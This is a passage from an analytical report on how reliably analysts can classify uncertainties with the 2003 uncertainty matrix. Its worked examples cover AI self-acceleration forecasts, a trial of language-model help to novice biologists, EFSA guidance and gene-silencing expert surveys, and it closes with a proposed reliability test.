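The analysts agree fully on the second row because both can see that the uncertainty is about an equation. A common assumption is that capability equals algorithmic efficiency *A* times training compute *T*. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme alternative in which capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* stays at 100 while *A* rises from 100 to 1,000, capability grows tenfold under the first formula and doesn't change under the second. Neither analyst can say which formula is closer to the truth.

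The analysts tag compute differently because they use different models. In the simplest model, the amount of compute is an input. In the wider one, more capable AI earns more money, which buys more compute, so the model calculates the amount. Neither analyst is wrong, because there is no agreed model of AI risk. Both have the same evidence about the future, which includes local opposition stopping at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

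They disagree over the first row because they view probability differently. The economist can turn the available measures into a range. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's own survey found a gain of 4 times, and the company also reported that its engineers were merging about 8 times as many lines of code each day. Spread over the same 16 points, these figures imply gains of 2% to 14% a point, all below the threshold. He might reasonably conclude that the loop is unlikely to sustain itself at present.

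The regulator would reply that the range mixes opinions with lines of code, and that the threshold is uncertain too. To get a return to research of 1, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which by their formula would cut the threshold to about 7%, below the present 9%. An estimate of 2.5 times a year would raise it to about 18%. Research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold.

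Forecasts do not settle the argument. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert put the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) put it at 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The economist could use all three numbers, but the regulator would point out that Clark was forecasting a different event, since automated research need not accelerate if new ideas become harder to find.

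As a compromise, the analysts could state a range of probabilities. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends this when analysts lack knowledge about an AI system, for example by giving a chance between 25% and 50% instead of exactly 40%. But the 2003 definitions don't settle whether such a range is statistical, so the analysts could agree on the range and still mark different columns. Mengesha and colleagues follow a firmer rule and give no estimate of harm if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or if experts cannot reach a consensus. Such a rule would make tags more consistent, although a narrow range can still rest on weak evidence.

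Developers' choices cause the disagreement in the last row. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by its internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The regulator can cite Walker and colleagues, who list individual behaviour and economic dynamics as sources of variability. The economist can answer that the companies already know much of what outsiders do not, and Cunningham and colleagues list spending figures that the companies could publish.

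Splitting the entry in two would help. Developers' spending so far is a fact that outsiders don't know, while their actions in 2028 depend partly on choices that nobody has made. Even then, an employee who has seen next year's budget would tag part of the second entry differently from an outsider. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives this unequal access to information as one reason why uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic.

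### Second illustration: do language models help novices in the laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 76 worked with the internet alone, and 77 also had the leading language models of summer 2025. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so.

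The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. So few people succeeded that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

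They then pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, using a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. The estimated probability that the effect is positive was 85.5%.

Suppose the two analysts are a statistician and a biosecurity assessor who share a diagram. The diagram leads from the number of people who attempt something dangerous, through their chance of success, to the resulting harm. The effect of language models on that chance is an input.

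| Uncertainty | The statistician's tags | The assessor's tags |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of mid-2025 models on the trial's tasks | Input. Statistical, because the trial gives an interval. Epistemic, because more participants would narrow it. | The same three tags |
| Average effect of today's models on the same tasks | Input. Statistical, with a wider interval. Epistemic. | Input. Scenario, because the trial has no data on today's models. Epistemic. |
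| How skilfully novices will use the models | Input. Statistical, from the spread among participants. Variability, because people differ. | Input. Scenario, because habits are changing. Epistemic, because studies of training would show what practice adds. |
| Whether success at the tasks indicates danger outside the trial | Context, because the trial did not cover it. Scenario. Epistemic. | Model structure, because the diagram assumes the link. Recognised ignorance, because he cannot list all the other obstacles. Epistemic. |

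When both analysts use the same diagram, they assign the same location in three of the four rows. They differ on the fourth because context and model structure overlap, and the same overlap affected the traffic-safety criterion.

The question in the second row is whether a trial of older models still gives a statistical answer. The pooled model predicts results for people and tasks outside the trial, but the newest language model available to participants came out in August 2025, so the statistician has to add an assumption to extend the result to today's models. Suppose she believes that newer models multiply the earlier effect by about 1.5, and is 95% sure that the factor lies between 0.75 and 3. Combining this with the trial's interval gives an effect of about 2.1, with a range from roughly 0.8 to 5.3. More than half of the variance behind that range (on a logarithmic scale) comes from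 her assumption, which the trial provides no evidence about.

The 2003 definitions support the assessor here, because they assign a deeper level of uncertainty when the data come from different circumstances. Hong and colleagues also caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk from frontier models. A statistician who accepts subjective probabilities can still give a number, and will think the assessor is discarding information.

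A companion study partly supports the assessor. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without, far above the actual rates in both groups. But the ratio they predicted, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval, so they may have been right about the effect and wrong only about how hard the tasks were.

The analysts could remove some of their disagreement by writing the date into the entry. "Do language models help novices?" covers the first two rows, and someone who took it to be about 2025 would correctly tag it as statistical. Mengesha and colleagues require every monitoring question to name the subjects, their exposure, a countable event and a period. A dispute stated in that form would be harder to misread.

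The third row raises the same difficulty as developers' choices. Some participants used the language models heavily and others hardly at all, but heavier use did not predict success in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse. The statistician expects people to differ however many she studies, so she marks variability. The assessor worries about what a determined person could learn to do, which nobody knows yet but further trials could show. They have different people in mind, and the entry's wording covers both.

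### When the dispute is about a word or a value

Some doubts in both disputes would remain even if every measurement were perfect. One is about what it means for a language model to "help". The group with language models did slightly worse at completing the core tasks, but it made better progress on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A second statistical model gave an estimated probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful help for a novice, so two readers could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the language models helped.

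People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues think could cover almost every technology in history. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for this reason, but their replacement is also ambiguous. They show that AI could accelerate at narrow skills, such as finding better algorithms, without accelerating at the broad skills that matter to the economy, so an analyst still has to decide which skills a dispute is about.

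Like the traffic-safety criterion, that decision could go under context or under model structure. Analysts must also choose a nature, and neither option fits, because the definition does not vary at random and no experiment will reveal it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* describes the doubt as whether a quantity, as defined, "is the right object to look at". If the analysts mark it as epistemic because they have to mark something, a ministry might pay for another trial when it needed to decide what it meant by "help".

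Disputes about values fit the matrix even less well. Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Two of their root conflicts concern causes, such as whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help, and an analyst can classify these under model structure. The matrix has no category for the other two, which concern whether the change is desirable and whether it warrants urgent action.

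Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, doubts whether comfort from an AI companion is the same good as human company, though he does not contest the measured reductions in loneliness reported by Eugenia Kuyda, who builds such companions. About a third of the conflicts on AI and relationships were over values, compared with 11% of the root conflicts on existential risk. The figure for relationships comes from a small sample, and speakers left over 40% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them.

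Because the 2003 matrix has no column for ambiguity, two analysts who follow it strictly will both leave out the question of how much extra risk justifies restricting access to a language model. Their tables will match on that point only because both are blank, and a reader may not notice that the parties are mainly arguing about it. Analysts who use a revised matrix with ambiguity as a third nature could record the question, but they would then have to decide whether a dispute over the validity of a probability is also ambiguity. Koçak and colleagues in effect decided that it is when they classed such disputes under values.

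### Which tags would be most and least stable?

If analysts received the same diagram and the same numbered list of uncertainties, they would probably agree most on location. Their one disagreement about location in the first illustration disappears once they share a model. For comparison, Jiao and colleagues obtained agreement of 0.67 for failure modes and 0.89 for concrete engineering causes. Agreement on location in AI risk disputes would probably be closer to 0.67, because context and model structure overlap.

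Analysts would probably agree less on location without a shared diagram. Two organisations working separately would usually lack one, because researchers have not agreed on a model of AI risk.

Level would probably have the second-highest agreement. Analysts should agree that the effect of mid-2025 language models in the trial is better understood than the future course of AI research, and an ordered scale gives them credit for that. They would disagree mostly on whether a particular uncertainty is statistical or scenario, depending on what each accepts as a probability.

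Analysts are likely to agree least on nature, after correcting for chance. Raw agreement might be high, because most analysts would call most uncertainties about AI epistemic. The exceptions would be more informative, but analysts are likely to disagree on them, especially when the uncertainty is about what developers or users will choose to do. Alpha for nature was close to zero in both of Krayer von Krauss's studies.

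These predictions deserve only moderate confidence. The prediction about nature has perhaps a 75% chance of being right, because direct evidence supports it and the illustrations suggest a reason for it. However, that evidence comes from twelve experts on genetically modified crops, who worked from their own knowledge. The prediction that location would be the most stable, given a shared diagram, has perhaps a 60% chance. Krayer von Krauss supplied the locations himself, so his studies offer no evidence on it, and the figures for AI incidents come mostly from people who had written or refined the categories they were applying.

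## Can the matrix still be used as a diagnostic?

Suppose two analysts share a diagram and a numbered list of uncertainties, and they agree on location 80% of the time, on level 70% and on nature 65%. These figures are illustrative, but their order seems likely for AI risk disputes. If agreement on each dimension is independent of agreement on the others, all three tags would match for about 36% of the uncertainties (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.65), or about seven out of 20.

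All three tags could match for 65% of the uncertainties if the disagreements fall on the same few, but for only 15% if each disagreement falls on a different uncertainty.

How much disagreement between analysts matters depends on how people use the matrix. Using it as a checklist to avoid overlooking uncertainties takes very little agreement, and using it as a shared vocabulary for reports takes more. Decision makers can also use the tags to decide what to do, funding research where an uncertainty is epistemic and choosing adaptive policies where it comes from variability. This use takes the most agreement, because a different tag means different advice.

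### Finding uncertainties

An uncertainty that an analyst enters in the wrong row is still on the list. Analysts who think differently may also do better as a pair. If each notices 70% of the uncertainties in a study and they miss them independently, together they notice 91% (1 − 0.3²), compared with 70% if they thought exactly alike.

In his interviews on gene silencing, for example, Krayer von Krauss asked what the diagram might have left out, which he counted as context uncertainty. Two people from a public-interest organisation, who were not among the five experts, described a case the study had not considered. Biologists can make a plant resist a virus by giving it one of the virus's genes and relying on the plant to silence that gene. Safety tests then examine a plant in which the gene is silent. If the silencing failed later, the plant would probably make much more of the viral protein,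 and the tests would no longer apply. Two experts found this plausible but doubted the protein would be a health risk, because ordinary fruit and vegetables probably contain a lot of viruses too.

The scenario came from an open question and from people with a different outlook, and tags played no part. This example supports using the matrix's rows as prompts, although a team without the matrix might have asked the same question.

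### What EFSA asks its assessors to classify

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, uses lists of uncertainty types in this way. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), its Scientific Committee tells assessors to check every part of an assessment against a list of common types, with nine headings for inputs, such as sampling and missing studies, and eleven for methods, such as excluded factors. The Committee advises assessors not to spend too long matching uncertainties to types, because the lists are meant "to facilitate identification of uncertainties, not to classify them".

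The Committee gives its reasons in a companion document, *Uncertainty in Scientific Assessment* (2018), which cites the 2003 matrix paper as an example of a more theoretical typology. The Committee accepts that a typology gives people a common language. But assessors may struggle to classify a source of uncertainty, and the Committee thinks classifying sources matters less than finding as many as possible.

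EFSA does require two classifications, and both affect what assessors do next. An uncertainty is "standard" if an established procedure already allows for it. For example, toxicologists often use a default factor of 100 to cover differences between species and between individuals. Assessors can skip standard uncertainties but have to evaluate all others case by case. They can usually tell whether an uncertainty is standard by checking what the procedure covers, and the Committee recommends that EFSA's panels write lists to make this easier.

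The other classification separates uncertainty from variability, because research can change what people know but not how much the world varies. The test is whether a quantity has one true value. The average body weight of Europeans on a given date does, but individual body weights differ. The right treatment also depends on the question. For example, the difference between animals and humans varies by chemical. Assessors studying one chemical should count this variation as part of their uncertainty, while those studying the joint risk from several chemicals should keep it separate.

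By this test, next year's rainfall at a given place is uncertain rather than variable, because it will have one true value. The 2003 matrix would classify it as variability. The two schemes conflict, but EFSA's at least gives an analyst something definite to check.

EFSA doesn't use levels. Assessors express the combined effect of as many uncertainties as possible as a probability, which can be a rough range, and describe the rest in words. Analysts who accept only observed frequencies as probabilities will object to this, as they would to Cooke. The Committee replies that assessors can give a probability for a well-defined answer without listing all the alternatives.

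### Using the terms in a report

The Committee's case against purely verbal descriptions also applies to the matrix. Assessors who judge an uncertainty differently may still choose the same word because they interpret the word differently. For example, two analysts might both write "scenario uncertainty" when only one of them can rank the possible outcomes. Analysts may therefore agree or disagree about an uncertainty whether or not their tags match.

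Analysts can avoid much of this by printing the criterion beside the tag. "We know the range of values but cannot say which are likelier" is hardly longer than "scenario uncertainty", and a reader who has never seen the matrix will understand it. Krayer von Krauss's verbal criteria for levels are already sentences like this. The tag is still useful as a heading for grouping similar uncertainties. For locations, a diagram with numbered parts serves the same purpose as a written criterion.

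No equally simple sentence works for nature, because "more research would help" is incomplete until the analyst says what research.

### Using the tags to decide what to do

Agreement of 65% on nature may be almost entirely due to chance. If two analysts each call a random 75% of uncertainties epistemic, they agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Agreement of 65% would then give a chance-corrected statistic of about 0.07, the same as the canola experts' alpha. When analysts agree on nature no better than chance, a decision maker's choice between research and adaptive policy depends on which analyst they ask.

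Krayer von Krauss drew this kind of advice from the votes in his silencing study. He suggested that research could reduce the uncertainty about four components, three with votes of 4–1 for epistemic uncertainty and one with a vote of 4–0. He thought research was unlikely to further reduce much of the uncertainty about double-stranded or aberrant RNA, which had a vote of 4–1 for variability.

These majorities are weaker than they look. Of the twelve items that all five experts classified, eight split 3–2 and four split 4–1. Coin tosses would have produced, on average, 7.5 splits of 3–2, 3.75 of 4–1 and 0.75 unanimous votes. The advice on double-stranded and aberrant RNA also fits poorly with the rest of the interviews. Two experts wanted to redraw that part of the diagram because scientists had recently discovered an enzyme, RNA polymerase IV, that might produce the aberrant RNA. Research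 was apparently still changing what was known about the component marked as unpromising on the basis of the vote.

Wrongly choosing an adaptive policy can also waste money. Walker, Marchau and Swanson (2010), in *Addressing Deep Uncertainty Using Adaptive Policies*, noted that such policies often cost more at first than static ones, and that there was not yet evidence of how well they work. A ministry that adopts one because of an unreliable tag may pay for flexibility when a modest study would have answered its question.

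### Can disagreement be useful?

Krayer von Krauss and colleagues could reply that they never recommended the matrix as a guide to action, since in 2006 they claimed only that it helps with reflection and communication. Krayer von Krauss's thesis also treats the diversity of answers as valuable. Regulators usually publish consensus documents, which often hide how much the experts disagree. Even the words experts agree on can mislead, because experts, policymakers and stakeholders may understand "likely" or "ignorance" differently. Krayer von Krauss has in mind a deliberative process in which these groups discuss the decision together. Vague terms can help there, because the participants have to work out what they mean.

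Analysts who fill in the matrix differently have more to discuss than analysts who fill it in identically. Even a misunderstanding is worth discovering, because if five specialists understand "epistemic" differently, the minister who reads their report probably will too. A low alpha would then be a finding about the experts that doesn't need to be explained away.

This is a good argument when people can question one another. But Krayer von Krauss interviewed his experts individually, so his studies show a range of views but not how discussion would affect them. He proposed trying the method with focus groups and running an experiment in which people make a decision after receiving the uncertainty information, both of which would test his defence directly.

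The defence also requires the disagreement to be larger where the science is disputed. If experts disagree just as much about well-understood components, their tags can't help a group choose what to discuss. The nature tags in the silencing study fail this requirement, because the experts' splits were close to what coin tosses would produce. The levels do better, because the experts mostly agreed at the extremes of the scale and only one differed from the rest on siRNA. A group that saw the siRNA scores could ask that expert to explain, and the answer might show whether the dispute was about RNA or about the scale. Readers of a published table without the expert's reasons can't ask, and may mistake a difference over words for a scientific controversy.

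### Which remedies would help?

**Declaring the model first** takes little effort and removes disagreements that come from using different diagrams. EFSA's Committee goes further in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, asking assessors to define each question so that some study could answer it, at least in principle, and to replace or define words such as "high" and "safe". For example, nobody could weigh every European on the same day, but imagining it makes clear what "average body weight" means.

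Written reasons are the best way to separate disagreement about the evidence from different readings of the terms, provided that analysts record both the facts they relied on and the definition they applied. Each analyst can then tag the uncertainty again using the other's facts. If the tags then match, the analysts had disagreed about the evidence. If both have the same facts and still choose different tags, they disagree about the terms or about what counts as a credible probability. One sentence from each analyst on the facts and one on the definition should usually be enough to show which.

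Having two people tag the uncertainties independently reveals disagreements before one analyst has persuaded the other, and makes the list of uncertainties more complete. It doubles the work, so a team might reserve it for the uncertainties that a sensitivity analysis has shown to matter.

Publishing the spread of tags keeps a dissenting view, such as the high score for siRNA, from being lost in an average. But a 4–1 vote on the nature dimension may give false confidence, so the spread should be published with the analysts' reasons and, ideally, the alpha for that dimension.

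Merging categories improves agreement less than it seems to, as the nine silencing components show. With scores of 0 to 1 counted as statistical uncertainty, scores above 1 and up to 3 as scenario uncertainty, and higher scores as recognised ignorance, two experts chose the same level 57% of the time. Alpha is 0.31 if every mismatch counts equally. Merging scenario uncertainty with recognised ignorance raises raw agreement to 68% and alpha to 0.38, while merging statistical with scenario uncertainty raises them to 80% and 0.33. Most of the improvement in raw agreement comes from more matches by chance. Merging also removes a distinction that decision makers may need. For example, a planner can test a dike against a list of possible floods, but not against floods that nobody has imagined.

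Dropping the nature column is reasonable if analysts would otherwise only put a mark in it. They should instead state which study would narrow the uncertainty, by how much and by when, or say that they cannot name one. A ministry could judge that answer without knowing what "epistemic" means. Engineers and risk assessors would still need to separate variability in their calculations, as EFSA's example of several chemicals shows, but they can do that inside the model, where the question being modelled determines the right treatment.

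### Assuming the deepest level

*Levels of Uncertainty*, a blog post about problem-solving, offers another way to settle disputes about level. It recommends treating an uncertainty at the deepest level anybody proposes until evidence persuades those who proposed it to accept a shallower one. The post cites the 2010 paper by Walker, Marchau and Swanson for a four-level scale, but it doesn't quote the paper for this recommendation, and the paper's published extracts don't contain it. Until somebody finds it in the paper, the recommendation is best treated as the blogger's own.

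It has some merit, whoever wrote it, because it requires people who claim to know more to give reasons. But it also lets one cautious person determine the result. The table shows how the nine silencing components would be classified before any argument.

| Rule | Statistical uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty | Recognised ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that Krayer von Krauss based on the averages | 5 | 3 | 1 |
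| Deepest level that any expert proposed | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Deepest level, leaving out expert 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A larger panel also tends to produce deeper tags. If each analyst has a 20% chance of proposing recognised ignorance, the chance that at least one does so is 67% for a panel of five and 89% for a panel of ten.

*Managing deep uncertainty* (2017) similarly defines deep uncertainty as covering cases where the parties to a decision "do not know or cannot agree" on how the system works, so a lasting disagreement between analysts is itself a reason for a deep tag. This makes sense if they disagree about how genes fall silent, but not if they disagree about what "scenario" means, so the rule should apply only after they have exchanged written reasons.

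### A feasible reliability test

The matrix needs empirical testing because logic cannot show that two people understand "recognised ignorance" in the same way. Sahlin and Troffaes, in *A note on EFSA’s ongoing efforts to increase transparency of uncertainty*, a comment on a paper by Lofstedt and Bouder, ask whether case studies are necessary when good logical arguments support a procedure for handling uncertainty. They may not be necessary for the rules of probability.

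The organisers could take three published assessments from different fields, draw a diagram of each model and list 20 uncertainties for each. Every entry would state one quantity or claim, with a place and a date. About a third should be clear cases, such as rain gauge error. Because an unbalanced list lowers alpha, neither nature should be the expected answer for much more than half the entries.

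Twenty analysts who did not help write the matrix would each tag the list independently, using only the documents provided, so that differences in background knowledge would matter less than in Krayer von Krauss's interviews. At five minutes an entry, each analyst would need about five hours.

Sixty entries are enough for a useful estimate of reliability. If two coders agree on nature 80% of the time, and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, their alpha is about 0.6, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. With ten coders, the margin is at most about 0.14. These margins account only for chance variation in which entries the organisers chose. A different group of coders might also give different answers.

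Ten of the analysts, chosen at random, would work from the 2003 definitions alone. The other ten would also have a codebook with worked examples, since the GRADE tests suggest that raters agree more when they follow steps. It would need at least these parts:

- For level, Krayer von Krauss's verbal criteria, including his version for model structure. That version runs from knowing exactly which model is right, through ranking or merely listing the candidates, to being unable to imagine any.
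- A rule for when experts' estimates count as a credible basis for probabilities.
- For location, an order in which to try the rows, so that an uncertainty that fits two rows always goes to the same one.
- For nature, an instruction to name a study that would narrow the uncertainty, and to mark variability only if no such study is conceivable.

The organisers would calculate alpha separately for location, level and nature in each group, giving partial credit for neighbouring levels. They would also report how often all three tags matched and publish every tag, so that others could repeat the calculation. The difference between the groups would show how much the codebook helped.

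In a second round, the coders would discuss the entries they had disagreed on most, then tag them again alone. They would record whether a fact or a definition had changed their minds. Agreement on the retagged entries might only mean that they remembered the group's decisions, so they should also tag 20 new entries that nobody had discussed. A higher alpha on these would suggest that the coders had learned a common rule.

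Before the discussion, each coder should also retag about ten of the original entries after a gap of several weeks. If coders often contradict their own earlier tags on nature, better definitions of the other dimensions will not make the nature column reliable. The organisers should therefore decide in advance the minimum alpha on the new entries that would justify keeping that column, and 0.667 is the obvious choice.
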